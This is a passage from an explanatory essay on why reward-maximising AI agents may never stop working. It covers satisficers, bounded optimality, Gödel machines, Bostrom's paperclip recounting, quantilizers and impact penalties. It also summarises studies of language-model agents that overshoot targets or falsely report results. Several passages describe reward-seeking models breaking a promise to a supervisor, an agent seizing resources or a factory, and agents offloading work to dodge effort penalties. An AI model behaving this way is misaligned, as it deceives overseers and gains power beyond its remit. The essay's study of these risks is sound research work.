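| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

A rough guess at the aspiration level is good enough here, since any level from 0.5 to 0.9 gives at least 0.71. But an agent that insists on a reward in the top 1% loses more than it gains, and one with a level above 1 would never stop. A satisficing agent needs no forecast while it searches, but whoever sets the level has to know that the agent can reach it with reasonable effort. The agent also can't tell from the rule whether a much higher level would have been worth the effort.

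In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian note that researchers have calculated the best aspiration levels for certain problems. They object that this work left the rest of the agent's design fixed and gave no general account of how to build an agent with limited resources.

### Bounded optimality

Calculating a reservation value also takes time, and so does deciding whether the calculation is worthwhile. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original decision.

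Deciding whether to keep computing also takes computation, which leads to a regress. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by judging the agent's whole program instead of each decision. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the environments the agent faces. This comparison already accounts for computation time, because a slow program acts late and earns less reward.

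Suppose that calculating the reservation value for the uniform boxes takes computing time that reduces an agent's reward by 0.05. A program that does the calculation earns 0.75 on average, while a program with 0.8 built in earns 0.8. Now suppose that in half of the searches each draw reduces the reward by 0.32 instead of 0.02. The best reservation value in those searches is only 0.2, and the program that always waits for 0.8 loses 0.7 on average. Over both kinds of search, the calculating program averages 0.45 and the fixed one 0.05. Which program is better therefore depends on the environments the agent will meet.

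A bounded-optimal agent doesn't need to know that it is bounded-optimal, but its designer has to know the machine, the environments and how to value the results. The designer also has to find the best program the machine can run, which is another maximisation problem and may be too large to solve. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. They also define asymptotic bounded optimality, a weaker property that is easier to achieve.

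### The Gödel machine

An agent could also search for improvements to its own program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that switching to the new version now gives a higher expected reward than keeping the current one. It starts with an ordinary method for earning reward and a second routine that searches for such a version and its proof.

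If the machine leaves its program as it is, it can keep looking for a better change. It therefore switches only when it has proved that waiting isn't worth more than switching, which makes the proof a stopping rule for the search. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching for proofs. The machine can prove this without knowing the highest possible reward because it only has to compare switching with waiting.

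Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any change that it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may miss good changes even with unlimited computing power. With limited resources, it also misses those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber notes that in some specially constructed environments it can never prove that any change is worthwhile, so it keeps its initial program, however poor that is.

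To find proofs, the machine needs axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, the rewards, the costs of its actions and how its environment may behave. The environment is the hardest to describe. If the axioms barely constrain it, the machine may be unable to find useful proofs. If they wrongly state that every reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the machine could prove that it should stop at 0.8 and miss the prize of 10, just as an agent with a bad forecast does.

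## Would a reward maximiser without a test of achievement ever stop?

The stopping rule for Pandora's boxes works because opening a box carries a penalty. In the example with uniform rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.02 per box made it worth stopping at 0.8. Without the penalty, the reservation value rises to 1, which the agent will practically never draw, so it always has a reason to open another box.

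The same argument applies to any search in which the agent can keep its best result. If more effort takes nothing away from the agent's reward, any chance of finding a higher reward gives that effort a positive expected gain. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore never stop if effort never reduces its reward and it always sees such a chance.

If the agent receives its reward only after it stops, it has no best policy. The best of $n$ free boxes is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, so opening one more box before stopping always raises the expected reward, but an agent that never stops gets nothing.

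### The agent that keeps counting its paperclips

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applies this argument to an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

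This agent knows the highest possible reward and has a goal test, but it can't be certain that the test gave the right answer. Suppose the reward is 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and after the first count there is a 1% chance of a mistake. If each recount finds half of the remaining mistakes and the agent corrects them, the first recount raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 0.995. After ten recounts it is about 0.99999, and an eleventh would still raise it slightly.

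Bostrom uses the example to argue that even an agent with a modest goal may want unlimited resources. A superintelligent agent without rivals could send out self-replicating space probes using so few resources that expansion would be worthwhile even if it had little use for what it gained. He adds that for agents that lack such technology, or compete with equally powerful ones, expansion may take more resources than it is worth.

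Endless recounting is different from cheating. An agent that cheats by changing its counter to show 32 gets the reward without making the paperclips, and may then stop. The recounting agent does make the paperclips, but puts far too much effort into confirming it.

### Why capping the reward is not enough

Even if a designer caps the reward, the agent can still gain from making more paperclips. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for making at least 32 good paperclips, and nothing extra for more. If each paperclip has a 1% chance of being faulty and the agent can't tell which ones are, making exactly 32 gives it a 72% chance of success. One spare raises the chance to 96%, and two raise it to 99.5%. Each further spare raises it slightly, but no number of spares makes success certain.

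*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, describes the same problem in an agent whose goal is to make ten paperclips. The agent always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing.

Capping the reward still makes a difference because the agent soon gains almost nothing from making another spare paperclip, so a small penalty for each one is enough to stop it. The same penalty may not stop an agent that earns 1 for every paperclip, because that agent gains as much from the millionth as from the first.

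The agent must also expect that more effort will reduce its doubt. If it suspects that its only camera shows paperclips that aren't there, counting them again with the same camera won't reduce that doubt, but getting a second camera might.

### When does stopping become the best choice?

Suppose each recount costs the agent $c$. If it plans $n$ recounts, its expected reward after costs is

$$1 - \frac{0.01}{2^n} - cn.$$

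With a penalty of 0.001 per recount, three recounts are best, because a fourth would add only about 0.0006. The table shows how the best number changes with the penalty. The last column assumes that recounts are less effective, so $n$ of them reduce the risk of a mistake only to $0.01/(n+1)$.

| Cost of a recount | Recounts if each finds half of the remaining mistakes | Recounts if the risk falls more slowly |
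|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | 99 |
| 0.000000001 | 23 | 3,161 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

If recounting has any downside, however small, the agent eventually stops, but how much effort it spends first depends on how quickly its doubt shrinks. Even without an explicit penalty for recounting, an agent with several goals loses time for the others while it recounts. Taking over large resources for recounting may also provoke people into shutting the agent down. Once the risk of shutdown is greater than the remaining risk of a mistake, more recounting lowers the expected reward.

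Discounting future rewards doesn't by itself make the agent stop. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for every day on which 32 good paperclips exist. Discounting makes a correction less valuable but never worthless, so a recount is still worthwhile if it takes away no reward. Bostrom points out that if effort does reduce reward, discounting shrinks future losses as well as future gains. For example, suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward in any year to gain 1.2 units a year later. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the gain is worth 1.08 at the time of the trade, so the agent should make the trade this year and will have the same reason to make it in 100 million years. With a factor of 0.8, the gain is worth 0.96, so the agent should never make the trade.

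Discounting favours stopping if further effort delays the reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 only when it hands over the paperclips, and a recount delays this enough to reduce the reward's value by 1%. The first recount then loses about 0.01 and gains only 0.005, so the agent should hand over the paperclips without recounting.

A deadline removes the agent's reason to keep working after a certain time. Bowling and colleagues use a definition of return in which the discount factor can depend on what has just happened, and a factor of 0 means that no later reward counts. If the factor is 0 at midnight, the agent gains nothing from recounting after that. Before midnight, it may still want to use every machine it can get.

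*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes an agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, that maximises only the reward in the current episode and works in a sealed room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent can't increase that episode's reward by gaining power outside the room.

Effort also becomes pointless if the agent is completely certain that it has received the maximum, such as a final score of 40 out of 40 tests passed. If it thinks there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it has misremembered the score, and checking is free and could correct a mistake, it should check. An agent that expects a reward every day still has a reason to protect the source of future rewards, however certain it is of today's.

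After a deadline has passed, or once the reward is guaranteed, continuing and stopping have the same expected reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. A small penalty for effort would make stopping strictly better.

### Satisficers, quantilizers and penalties

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its aspiration level. If it requires a 98% chance of having 32 good paperclips, and one count makes it 99% sure, it can stop counting.

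However, a satisficer may choose to maximise. A plan to take over a factory and count the paperclips for a thousand years also gives at least a 98% chance, so it passes the same test. The satisficer might also build a second agent that maximises, if that were an easy way to reach its level. The satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. If it searches simple plans first and takes the first acceptable one, it will probably count once and stop. A designer who relies on the agent stopping needs to know the order in which it searches.

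A *quantilizer*, an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, starts with ordinary plans, such as those human workers would follow, and the probability of each. It ranks them by expected reward and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to the original probabilities. For example, it could generate 1,000 ordinary plans and pick one of the best 100 at random. This requires only a plan's rank among ordinary plans, not its distance from the maximum.

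Restricting the choice to a share $q$ makes each remaining plan $1/q$ times as likely. If 1 worker in 1,000 would go on counting for weeks, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has at most a 1% chance of doing so. On average, it also causes at most ten times as much harm as ordinary behaviour, even if nobody has worked out how to measure that harm.

The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. If 1% of the original plans are dangerous and also earn the most reward, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will always choose a dangerous one. With a larger $q$ the agent is safer but earns less, and with a very small $q$ it behaves almost like a maximiser. The risk also adds up over many decisions. If each decision has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions may still cause one disaster on average.

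The third approach is to subtract a penalty for effort or for impact on the world. An effort penalty works like a penalty for recounting, but it has to cover all the effort the agent causes. If it covers only the agent's own computing time, the agent can avoid it by having other machines do the counting.

An impact penalty might depend on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, so acquiring a factory would be penalised far more than making one paperclip. Critics argue that a strict limit may block useful work, while a lenient one may allow the first steps of a harmful plan. The agent may also be unsure how much impact it has had, which gives it a new reason to keep checking if measuring the impact has no downside and the agent can undo some of it.

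### Does a trained agent seek reward at all?

The argument so far assumes that the agent chooses actions by their expected reward. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, notes that Bostrom's more general thesis combines the claim that certain means would help agents achieve many different goals with the claim that agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. The paperclip case needs a similar step, because even if another recount would raise the expected reward, the agent will carry it out only if its decisions respond to that increase.

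Some alignment researchers object that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. In a basic policy gradient method, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives return $R$, and the training program changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A positive return makes the action more likely in similar situations. The return determines how strongly the program changes the policy, but the policy need not predict the return or represent it at all. When training ends, the program stops making these updates, and the policy keeps whatever habits it has acquired.

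Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. The robot may later learn that the button causes the training updates, but this gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek updates. Similarly, an agent that always made 32 paperclips, counted them once and finished may have learned to do just that. If so, it will stop after one count, even though a second would raise its expected reward.

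Proofs that reinforcement learning converges to an optimal policy don't refute this objection. They typically assume that the agent tries every action in every state often enough, and an agent in the real world would probably destroy itself by doing so. An agent that has never pressed the button can't have learned from the result. The objection applies most directly to policy gradient methods, while an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of its reward is much closer to a maximiser.

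One reply is that training selects for reward. If a capable system understands its situation, it will earn more by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by completing the task, wherever the two differ. Gradient updates should then favour reward-seeking over time. In practice, the reward rarely matches the task perfectly, so the two usually differ somewhere. Defenders of the objection answer that training can only strengthen tendencies the policy already shows, and that an agent that already cares about the task may avoid actions that would change its goals. Several participants in this debate settled on the weaker claim that trained agents won't necessarily seek reward.

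The argument for endless effort applies to any goal that the agent maximises, not only reward. If training produces an agent that cares only about having 32 paperclips and maximises the probability that it has them, it will keep recounting them even though it doesn't care about reward. To avoid endless effort, training must produce an agent that either doesn't maximise anything in this way or also cares about limiting its effort.

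There is evidence that some language models respond to what they believe earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that described what a grader rewards, then checked whether the models' choices changed. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty.

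The tendency to side with the grader generally rose during reinforcement learning. It was also stronger in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. That version's choices shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. These results count against the general claim that trained models ignore reward. But the tests only measure which of two options a model chooses, so they don't show that it would keep working indefinitely for a slightly higher expected reward.

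### What language-model agents do after reaching a target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can hold a quantity at a target instead of increasing it without limit. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple text-based tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model received the current values and its reward, then output how much to consume. In the tasks with targets, the reward was highest at the target and fell on either side of it, and random changes kept moving the value away from the target.

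Both models mostly succeeded when they had one target. When they had two independent targets, they often started well but later pushed one value far above its target, sometimes neglecting the other. One model increased its consumption at every step. In another task, two quantities each brought diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to balance them. Without a hint, both models frequently maximised one and ignored the other. An explicit hint to balance them helped a lot, but some trials still failed.

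Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble runaway optimisation and that the models aren't simply becoming incoherent. But overshooting a target lowered the reward, so the models were not maximising it. A competent reward maximiser would have stayed at both targets. An agent can therefore fail to stop for reasons unrelated to the argument about expected reward.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suggest several possible causes of the failures. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, or fall back on a habit of maximising that it learned in training. The researchers have not established the cause, but the failures began long before the models ran out of space for their message history. They recommend reading individual runs, because failures start at different times and averages hide them. Both models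 are small and date from 2024, so the failure rates may not apply to current systems.

In newer experiments, some agents complete a task without recognising that they have finished. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models in simulated houses. The agents saw only images from their own viewpoint, received no signal of success, and had to end each episode with a report on the result. An agent might turn on a lamp and then keep moving around the house.

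In the simplest type of task, the agent had to click on a visible object. InternVL3.5-38B did so in 99 of 125 episodes but ended only 20 with a correct report. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 115 and reported all of them correctly. InternVL3.5-38B often ran out of steps without reporting anything, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often reported a false result. Telling the agents whether their actions had worked helped them complete more tasks, but some still failed to report correctly.

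Agents that operate phones can also keep acting after they reach the goal. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) reports that the agent OS-Atlas, when told to turn on Bluetooth, sometimes kept tapping the switch, turning Bluetooth on and off. The paper attributes this mistake to poor monitoring of progress. A careful maximiser would check the setting again without changing it.

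Habit is another possible explanation. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) finds that models sometimes continue a familiar sequence of actions without properly using the task description. An agent that has always put a book on the shelf after picking it up may do so again even when the task calls for something else. The models' attention to the task description gradually fell during training.

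Some agents stop before they have to. In an example from *RobotWorld* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robot arm that had to hang up mugs. With 35 of its 800 steps left, it judged that it didn't have time to hang another mug, and used those steps to return the arm to its starting position. An agent that maximised its probability of finishing the task would have tried to hang another mug, provided that the extra steps carried no penalty and it saw even a small chance of success.

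Developers don't have to let the agent decide when to stop. *openJiuwen* (2026), a framework for coding agents, uses an evaluator that judges after each attempt whether the task is complete, blocked or worth continuing. The evaluator can rely on the agent's own report, a separate assessment or both. The framework also limits attempts, time or resources, and stops the agent when it reaches a limit, whatever the evaluator concludes. This prevents an agent from recounting forever, but it can also stop one that was about to find a real mistake.
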